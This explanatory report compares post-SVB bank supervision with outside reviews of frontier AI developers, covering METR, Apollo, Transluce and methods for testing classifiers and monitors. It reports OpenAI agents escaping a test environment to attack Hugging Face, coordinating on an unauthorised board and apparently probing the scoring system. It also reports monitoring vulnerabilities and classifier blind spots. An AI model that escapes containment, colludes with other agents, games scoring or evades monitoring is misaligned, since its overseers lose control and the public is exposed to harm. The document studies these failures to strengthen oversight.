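Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, including 12 Matters Requiring Immediate Attention (MRIAs), according to the Federal Reserve. The oldest dated from June 2019. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* noted that the total was about three times the number at similar banks. But only six findings concerned liquidity and one concerned interest-rate risk. Nearly half were about information technology, data, security or outside vendors.

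### What supervisors missed

Supervisors issued findings on some of Silicon Valley Bank's most important weaknesses very late or not at all. They issued the only open finding on interest-rate risk in November 2022, four months before the bank failed, and it concerned the bank's modelling. Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk* reports that the inspector general found supervisors had not reviewed interest-rate risk separately, despite warnings about rising rates.

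The 2021 liquidity review also had a narrow scope. The letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2021) described it as a review of the bank's practices for managing liquidity risk rather than its actual liquidity position. The examiners could therefore report accurately that the stress tests were poor without judging how much cash the bank could raise in a crisis.

Earlier reviews had been lighter still. Until 2021, one examiner typically covered liquidity, interest-rate risk and the investment portfolio, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. (SVBFG was the bank's parent company.) Supervisors rated liquidity "strong", the best rating, and so examined it less. In August 2021, a larger team of specialists found weaknesses in the bank's practices that violated guidance for banks of every size.

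### Why supervisors were slow to act

Supervisors failed to act on the liquidity findings, although they knew about the problems for 16 months. In November 2021 the new team considered lowering the bank's governance rating. Federal Reserve staff in Washington let the team skip that year's rating to gather more support for a downgrade first. The team began a governance examination in early 2022, reported three MRIAs in May, and lowered the rating in August. Even then, the liquidity rating fell only from "strong" to "satisfactory".

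The Federal Reserve concluded that the May findings were serious enough for supervisors to have recommended an enforcement action with compensating controls, which limit risk while a bank fixes its problems. These controls could have included limits on the bank's risk-taking, more reports to its board or an independent review. According to study notes by AnalystPrep, supervisors started preparing a memorandum of understanding, but the bank failed before they delivered it. Under a 180-day target like the OCC's, they would have had to propose an action by late September 2022.

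Several things slowed the supervisors down. The previous team had rated the bank's management satisfactory in May 2021, and the new team was reluctant to reverse that rating within seven months without more examination work. The bank was still profitable, which made its weaknesses look less urgent. Supervisors also gave it credit for progress even when it still fell short of the standard. For example, it had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, but supervisors didn't cite this as a violation because the bank was looking for one.

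The role of the wider policy climate is more disputed. Staff told the Federal Reserve that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required it. In 2021 they warned Silicon Valley Bank that a memorandum on its information technology was coming, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, notes that Michael Barr, who led the review as vice chair for supervision, blamed this change in policy for impeding supervision. The inspector general was more critical of the staff and did not blame a less assertive culture, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

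The abandoned memorandum is good evidence that the climate affected at least one decision. It is harder to tell how much the climate delayed the others, since Barr's team relied partly on interviews and finished in under seven weeks. Faster action might not have saved the bank, because interest rates were already rising by the spring of 2022 and an order based on the May findings might not have dealt with its securities.

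### When a narrow examination should widen

The weaknesses in liquidity management led supervisors to widen their inquiry to the bank's governance, which was sensible. But they had to decide to do this during the process, and they waited for the results before lowering the rating. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a more automatic system, the Reactor Oversight Process, since 2000.

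The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long graded inspection findings and performance indicators green, white, yellow or red. When engineers can calculate how much a finding raises the yearly chance of reactor core damage, an increase of less than one in a million is green. White covers increases up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher. The plant's combined results determine how broadly the NRC inspects next.

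| Plant's results | NRC response |
|---|---|
| All green | Routine inspections only |
| One or two white | A narrow extra inspection (procedure 95001) of whether the operator has found the cause, checked how far the problem extends and taken steps to prevent a repeat |
| One yellow, or at least three white in related areas | A broader inspection (95002), in which inspectors check the extent of the problem themselves and ask whether a weak safety culture contributed |
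| One red, several yellow, or a serious decline that persists | A wide review (95003) of several safety areas, the safety culture, and the operator's ability to find and fix its own problems |
| Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate without the NRC's permission |

Inspectors ask whether the same fault exists elsewhere and whether the same cause could produce different faults. Both questions would be useful for the classifier. The first would mean checking for other unapproved exemptions. As for the second, if one engineer acting alone can switch off screening, one engineer may also be able to approve a model's release or copy its weights. The NRC has the operator answer these questions after a minor problem, but its own inspectors investigate after a worse one.

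An AI regulator could set similar rules in advance. After one moderate finding, it might check that the developer had repaired that control. A serious finding or several moderate ones might lead to a review of all the developer's misuse controls, and a repeated serious failure might lead to a full audit. The thresholds would depend more on judgement than the NRC's do, because nobody can yet calculate how much an unscreened customer raises the yearly chance of a biological attack.

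This system also depends on examiners detecting the first problem. If supervisors had used it at Silicon Valley Bank, they could have widened the liquidity review sooner, but it wouldn't have led them to act on interest-rate risk that nobody had examined.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

American bank supervisors have since changed how they issue and close findings. In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) told Federal Reserve staff to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation. If examiners had rated a bank's internal audit function satisfactory, they were to rely on its auditors to validate corrections. They were also to close each finding as soon as the bank corrected the problem, then monitor whether the correction lasted.

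The Federal Reserve replaced that statement in an April 2026 update, and another update followed in September. The April text set a higher threshold for safety-and-soundness findings. A deficiency must have caused significant financial harm or create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank doesn't correct it. An enforcement action for an unsafe practice requires "abnormal" probability and harm, meaning substantially more than significant. The April update also omitted the instruction to monitor corrections after closure. Instead, if a correction doesn't last, examiners are to issue a new finding or take stronger action.

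The OCC and FDIC put their version into a regulation, effective 2 November 2026. It defines an "unsafe or unsound practice" for the first time and sets the financial test for MRAs. The Federal Reserve did not join the regulation but has adopted similar standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The regulation still allows MRAs for any violation of banking law, although the agencies intend to issue them only for substantive ones. In August, the OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention for Violations of Laws and Regulations* (2026) proposed separating substantive violations from technical ones in the regulation itself.

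In February 2026 the OCC began applying the new approach to old findings too, reviewing outstanding MRAs to see whether they concerned material financial risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026).

### Should examiners issue fewer findings?

Supporters of the changes argue that managers and examiners can deal with only so many problems at once. The record at Silicon Valley Bank partly supports them. The bank had 15 open findings about technology, data and vendors but just one about interest-rate risk. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared this kind of supervision to management consulting and called for more attention to the core financial risks that led to the bank's failure. In a Federal Reserve statement (2025), Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair, described the new approach as "sharpening"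 the agency's focus, not narrowing it.

Critics told the OCC and FDIC that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this didn't match their experience. They also argued that the new MRA test could have addressed Silicon Valley Bank's risks before it failed, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022.

This is true of the test as written, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. Supervisors at the bank had the power to act in 2022. They hesitated partly because the bank's finances looked healthy and they thought they needed more evidence. A higher threshold could make the next team hesitate too, especially if it has to estimate the probability and size of a future loss. But the agencies have a good point about priorities, since a longer list of minor findings wouldn't have helped either.

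For AI controls, a better rule might be to limit minor findings but keep the threshold low for failures that could cause severe harm. An untidy approval form needn't become a formal finding, but an engineer's ability to switch off a control against biological weapons should, even if nobody has yet misused it, because waiting for evidence of harm would defeat the purpose of the control.

### Who should validate the repair?

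Relying on internal auditors saves work. They know the company's systems and can test a correction without waiting for the next examination. If they do the work well, a second test by the regulator may add little. Under the April 2026 principles, Federal Reserve staff must still assess the auditors' validation before relying on it. Staff can validate the correction themselves if the bank's internal audit function is ineffective or missing, or if the auditors haven't validated the correction.

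These safeguards work only if supervisors already know which audit functions are weak. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors criticised its audit department's oversight of liquidity in November 2021 and the department as a whole in May 2022. In the May letter, quoted in Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review*, they called the department "slow and reactive" in testing important risk programmes. If they had relied on the department's validations before discovering this, they could have closed findings that the bank hadn't corrected.

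An AI regulator would start without years of ratings to show which developers' internal auditors it can trust. It could let internal auditors validate the exemption repair, because comparing approvals with server settings is simple and an examiner can repeat part of the check. It should test the Swahili repair itself, or appoint an outside expert, because the result depends on who writes the requests and how hard they try to get past the classifier. If the regulator's own test results kept matching the auditors' results, it could rely more on the auditors.

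### Limits on use while the developer makes repairs

An AI regulator following the same sequence would need the power to issue a binding finding, demand evidence of the repair, check that evidence, and penalize the developer for missing the deadline. It would also need a way to protect the public in the meantime. The European Commission can request measures that restrict a model, but for a systemic risk it must first complete an evaluation that raises a serious concern. New York's and California's reporting laws don't provide for an examination that would produce such a finding.

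Suppose the developer needs three months to retrain its classifier for Swahili. Customers send about 600,000 Swahili requests a month, of which 60 seek help with biological weapons, and the classifier misses 24 of those. Without a temporary measure, it would let about 72 through before the repair was ready. The number could be far higher if attackers learned of the weakness and started writing in Swahili, so the regulator should keep the details confidential until the developer has fixed the classifier.

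The developer could translate each Swahili request into English and have the classifier screen the translation as well. If this raised detection to 95% but wrongly blocked 2% of harmless requests, about nine harmful requests would get through in three months instead of 72, and about 36,000 harmless ones would be blocked. The regulator could reduce the number of harmless requests blocked by exempting customers such as hospitals after the developer had verified them. If translation didn't work, the regulator could require the developer to refuse all biology questions in Swahili from unverified customers. Taking the whole model offline would be harder to justify unless attackers could easily get past the classifier in other languages too.

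When the regulator imposes these limits, it should also decide the conditions for lifting them. For example, the developer could stop translating requests once the new classifier had blocked all 299 of the biologists' requests and the examiners had confirmed that every server was running it. The finding would stay open until the examiners had tested enough live traffic. If the developer missed its three-month deadline, the limits would remain in force, and the regulator would have to explain in writing any decision to grant more time.

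## What have the first narrow reviews of AI developers examined and found?

No regulator has yet completed a targeted examination of a frontier developer, but outside researchers, mostly from nonprofits, have carried out narrow reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI since 2025. The developers take part voluntarily and negotiate what the researchers may see and publish, and the researchers cannot require them to correct anything. The reviews still give some idea of what outsiders can learn about a single claim or incident in a few weeks, and how much of it they can tell the public.

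### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, but at Anthropic it has mostly reviewed documents. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which its staff argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR checks whether the evidence supports the argument. Unlike someone testing a classifier, a reviewer of these reports can find a flaw in the reasoning without running any tests, but can also approve sound reasoning that depends on a measurement nobody has repeated.

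The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own employees and one by METR. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic also applied the conclusion to future models within a stated scope, which raises the same difficulty as the replaced classifier.

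In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic revised the report during the review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the version of 11 February, and a second review covered a version METR received on 3 March. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved the report in places. METR published both reviews on 12 March, before Anthropic had updated the public report. METR (2026) expected the update to match the March version in content, and promised another review if any changes materially affected its opinion.

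Publishing both reviews was a sensible way to handle a document that was still being revised. Bank examiners also let managers respond to a draft, but the public never sees what changed. Here, anyone can compare METR's two reviews to see how its assessment changed.

METR disagreed more sharply with Anthropic in May. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) again published an original review and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. Even in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR was in much the same position as an accountant who can't get enough evidence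 for a clean conclusion, which doesn't mean that it thought the risk was high.

### The August report and its missing evidence

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October and the section on automated research in November, according to METR's publication list. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but was less confident. Models scored too close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests for the tests to measure further progress.

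METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before serious danger. The disagreement about the threshold still matters, because a developer that recognises a warning late will also be late to take any precautions that depend on it.

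METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. The same day, it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

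METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Readers therefore rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because another expert might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

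The conflict was especially severe because the review covered how AI accelerates Anthropic's research, and those details are what a competitor would most like to know. A review of a misuse classifier would face less of a conflict, since a competitor would gain little from learning that the classifier blocked all 299 sampled requests. The examiners would still have to withhold any wording that got past the classifier, but mainly to keep it from attackers.

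### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both nonprofits, in to investigate. They had two days on site at first, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). On 26 August, METR published what it called a "brief independent investigation".

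The researchers reconstructed much of what the agents had done. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The isolation between agents had therefore failed, as well as the barrier around their test environment. A developer that repaired only the outer barrier would leave the agents able to communicate with each other.

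METR was more tentative about why the agents attacked, since investigators can count messages in a log but have to infer a motive from what the agents wrote and did. The agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked, and less to steal the answers.

The three reviewers also had far too much material to read. If they had all spent eight hours a day on site only reading, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand the aims of many AI agents working together.

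Random sampling could reduce one part of this problem. Suppose an AI agent had sorted all 70,000 items by whether they discussed the attack. The researchers could have read 299 at random, and if they agreed with the sorting every time, they could put the error rate at no more than about 1%. At two minutes per item, the reading would take about ten hours. But checking items one at a time wouldn't reveal whether the AI had missed a plan that makes sense only when someone reads fifty messages together, and such plans were much of what the investigators wanted to find.

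The investigation also covered only one incident, so even a thorough account can't establish how common such failures are. In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November, California's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Tests of monitoring systems

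Two other reviews came closer to a targeted examination because the researchers tested a control that was in use. Anthropic and OpenAI both have systems that monitor what their AI agents do internally. A METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR announced in March 2026. One researcher each from METR and Redwood then tested OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August, with similar results.

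The OpenAI test had stricter terms, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and their devices never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

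OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. A bank examiner would mark such a finding as "pending validation", but here nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to keep the finding open. The result also covers only the system as of 21 July or earlier. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring while the researchers worked, so the summary described an older system by the time they published it in October.

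### Anthropic's three tiers of access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a more formal arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it couldn't publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let outsiders see that information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic had also committed to outside evaluation in the White House Accord.

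CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More internal information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge publicly |
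| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Similar to the second tier |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier at that point. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

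Some security specialists welcomed the arrangement, but Jacob Krell of the firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, leaving some areas unreviewed. His objection is a good reason not to treat METR's presence as a full audit, but it is weaker against a narrow review, since six people could examine one classifier very thoroughly.

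### SecureBio's review

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It had already published a pilot review of the previous Risk Report, and in October it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was still planning model evaluations and adversarial tests with Anthropic.

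The chapter is especially well suited to outside review. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that it had earlier missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, and retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An outside examiner who knew which traffic to test would have had a good chance of finding such a long gap. If the gap fell within a single year, a random test day that year would have had about a 92% chance of falling inside it, compared with 8% for a 30-day gap.

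The approval rule makes a first-tier review harder to interpret. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews, five favourable and five critical, and the developer approves all the favourable ones but only one critical one. The public would see six reviews, five of them favourable, and could reasonably conclude that the developer's controls were sound. There is no evidence that Anthropic has blocked a review in this way, but readers can't rule it out from the published reviews alone. METR's right to publish without approval removes most of that doubt.

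The negotiations over these terms were difficult. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

OpenAI had set out its own expectations in September, listing four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles, including time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delaying publication makes sense for a weakness that attackers could use, such as the classifier's blind spot in Swahili. It is harder to justify for a finding that is only embarrassing, such as a manager who approved a release without reading the test results.

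On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's control over them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access, according to the OpenAI text quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

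Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce will have access to a handful of models and to the written reasoning they produce before answering. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

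Goodfire, by contrast, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for this work, which supports Mowshowitz's view that it looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but work done mainly to help the developer gives outsiders less reason for confidence than a review they can read.

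### Apollo's four claims

Apollo has the most clearly defined task. Weeks earlier, in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it had proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by a developer. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four such claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control.
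2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not lead models to attempt subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during OpenAI's internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose models made five separate attempts during internal use. If OpenAI's monitors catch 30% of attempts, they would miss all five about 17% of the time, so a lack of alerts would be weak evidence that no attempts occurred. At a 90% catch rate, they would almost never miss all five. Apollo therefore has to judge how good the monitoring is before it can interpret a lack of alerts. Evidence for the second claim has the same limit as the two-week attack test on the classifier.

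OpenAI is giving Apollo selected models, including unreleased ones and intermediate versions from training, along with training data, monitoring records and access to some researchers. It can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it could be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the remaining questions, each describing its methods and limitations.

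### Information from staff

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee not on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish material based on discussions with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

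Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring system was switched off for a week in October. If the monitoring records are empty for that week, Apollo can publish the finding without anyone's permission. If Apollo can't see those records, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers that it asked about a matter relevant to the third claim and received no attestation, but it can't report the engineer's account.

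The rule's requirement for corroboration is reasonable and normal in an examination, since engineers can be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. The requirement to involve OpenAI before talking to other staff is much harder to defend. Employees who want to report a problem would first have to become known to their employer, and many would stay silent instead.

### The dispute over redactions

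In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right the paper calls "meta-transparency" and describes as essential to the pilot.

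A finding can be both confidential and unfavourable. For example, if a model failed 12% of an internal test that OpenAI has never published, the figure would be both. Transluce can partly address this problem by taking disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so it can act on evidence that the public never sees, but it belongs to the organisation under review.

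Transluce also accepted a broader restriction that bars it from publishing results about models OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident arose long before the stage at which outsiders usually test a model, so the most serious problems may appear in versions that Transluce can't discuss.

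### Does the programme meet Altman's pledge?

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics argue that the November terms fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the magazine criticises also appear in the assessors' own announcements.

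OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can request statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord.

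Mowshowitz accepts that the programme may satisfy the Accord but not the earlier, stronger pledge. He is glad it exists because OpenAI did it voluntarily and he considers the partners credible. The first phase doesn't deliver what Altman pledged. The strongest evidence is Transluce's statement that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI could still keep the pledge later, and Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment planned for early 2027.

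### How the reviews compare

Publication terms have varied widely even for a single reviewer, METR. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved only which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report itself. By November, METR could publish its assessment of Anthropic without approval and describe what was missing. Reviewers have obtained better terms over time, but each had to negotiate them with the company under review.

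| Review | Question | Access and time | Result by early December 2026 | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's pilot report (October 2025) | Is the risk of sabotage by the models very low? | Redacted and unredacted drafts | METR agreed | Anthropic released the review with its report |
| METR, Opus 4.6 sabotage report (March 2026) | Does the evidence support Anthropic's case? | Unredacted report and other material | Evidence generally clear; more analysis needed in places | METR published reviews of both versions |
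| METR, February Risk Report (May 2026) | Is the risk from automated research very low? | Additional non-public material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion | METR published an original and an updated review |
| METR, August Risk Report (November 2026) | The same question, for newer models | Private version and extensive internal data | Risk low, but models may have crossed the early warning threshold | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |
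| METR and Greenblatt, Hugging Face attack (August 2026) | What did the agents do, and why? | Three people, six days on site | About 700 agents took part; motive less certain | Public report |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring (July to August 2026) | Could agents evade monitoring? | Two people, three weeks | Several vulnerabilities; repairs not verified by the reviewers | Broad summary only; redactions not disclosed |
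| SecureBio, Anthropic's August chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Does the chapter hold up? | Narrow, first-tier access | Under way in October | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Are four claims about subversion true? | Six people, four months | None yet | Two reports; OpenAI may redact, and Apollo may explain the effect |
| METR at OpenAI | Did the largest training run produce misaligned behaviour? | Selected model versions and records from one run | None yet | Reports to follow |
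| Transluce at OpenAI | Do OpenAI's own tests detect bad behaviour? | Six weeks, a handful of models | None yet | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What is happening inside models during training? | Interpretability researchers inside OpenAI | None yet | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

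## How much access does an examiner need?

Outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI have had to negotiate their access, which has ranged from a few drafts of a report to a company laptop. The access an examiner needs depends on the claim under review. For example, an examiner with a complete copy of the model might still be unable to tell whether a manager approved its release.

### Three levels of access to a model

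An examiner with black-box access sees only what a customer would. White-box access also lets her inspect the model's weights and its activations (the numbers it calculates while working on a request), and may let her retrain it. Grey-box access falls between the two and has no fixed definition. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) explains that white-box methods can help show why a model behaves as it does, while black-box tests examine only the behavior itself.

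The labels for levels of access are loose enough to cause misunderstandings. Brundage and colleagues describe their lowest level of assurance as "black-box", but it includes access to the model's written reasoning, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and a switch that turns its safety classifiers on and off. An agreement should therefore list the examiner's exact permissions.

The switch is especially useful. Suppose examiners send 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons through an ordinary account, and 991 fail. They can't tell whether the misuse classifier blocked these requests or the model refused them. Perhaps the model refuses 97% by itself and the classifier catches only 70%. If the two fail independently, 0.9% of requests get through (3% × 30%), so the classifier looks excellent. But if an attacker found a way to stop the model refusing, three in ten requests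 would get through. Examiners could discover this weakness by testing the classifier with a version of the model that never refuses.

### What each level can test

The table applies the three levels to a misuse classifier, the protection of a model's weights, and a release gate.

| Claim | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Evidence from outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons | Whether test requests get through from an ordinary account | How many the classifier stops without the model's help, and by what margin | Weaknesses that an attacker could find by studying the classifier's code and weights | Traffic logs and exemption records, to show who bypasses it |
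| Only 40 approved employees can copy the model's weights | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | A list of all copies, server logs, staff records and a supervised attempt at theft |
| No model goes on sale until a named manager approves its test results | Whether customers can already use the model | Whether the examiners get the same test results as the developer | Whether the tests missed hidden abilities | Approval records, release times and interviews |

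More access to the model helps examiners assess the classifier but hardly helps them assess weight security. A copy of the weights doesn't show how many other copies exist or who can reach them, and it gives the developer one more copy to guard. Examiners would learn more by comparing the list of 40 approved employees with the accounts that opened the files over the past year, which could reveal that a former contractor's account still works. They could also have security specialists try to steal a harmless file that the developer stores in the same way as the weights.

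Examiners checking the release gate need to reconstruct the decision to release a model. If customers began using the model at 1 p.m. on 3 March and the manager approved the results at 4 p.m., the developer broke its rule. If a 200-page report arrived at 9.50 a.m. and the manager approved it at 10, the developer technically kept the rule, but examiners would have to ask the manager what she read. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing release checklists, decision records and logs of problems that staff escalated. They also recommend that auditors interview staff in several departments to learn how practice differs from policy. Examiners should also ask which models the gate has delayed, because the approval may be a formality if it has never delayed one.

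### Is the reviewed system the deployed one?

Model access is useful only if the examiners test the system that customers use. To check this for the classifier, they compared file hashes and settings across every server and sent known requests through ordinary accounts. But a hash comparison is unreliable if the program that reports the hashes is faulty or an engineer runs it on the wrong server by mistake.

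Examiners could independently check whether the review copy matches the live service by using a statistical signature, which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to develop from the second of the paper's assurance levels upwards. Examiners could put the same questions to both systems many times and compare how often each gives a particular answer. If the review copy gives a certain answer 60% of the time and the live service gives it 50% of the time, examiners would need about 390 trials on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using several questions would make the check more sensitive.

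A classifier only blocks a request or lets it through, so its signature should come from borderline cases. If the developer has raised the blocking score from 0.50 to 0.55, requests that score 0.52 will start to get through, but clearly harmful requests will still be blocked, so a test set of obvious cases would miss the change.

A mismatch is good evidence that the systems differ, but a match can't prove that they are identical. Two versions may behave the same on every test question but differently on a rare question outside the test. The developer may also send some customers to another version. Hardware attestation could provide stronger evidence. A chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the developer can't copy. Brundage and colleagues include attestation only in their highest assurance level, which was not yet feasible when they wrote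 in January 2026.

### When a model recognises a test

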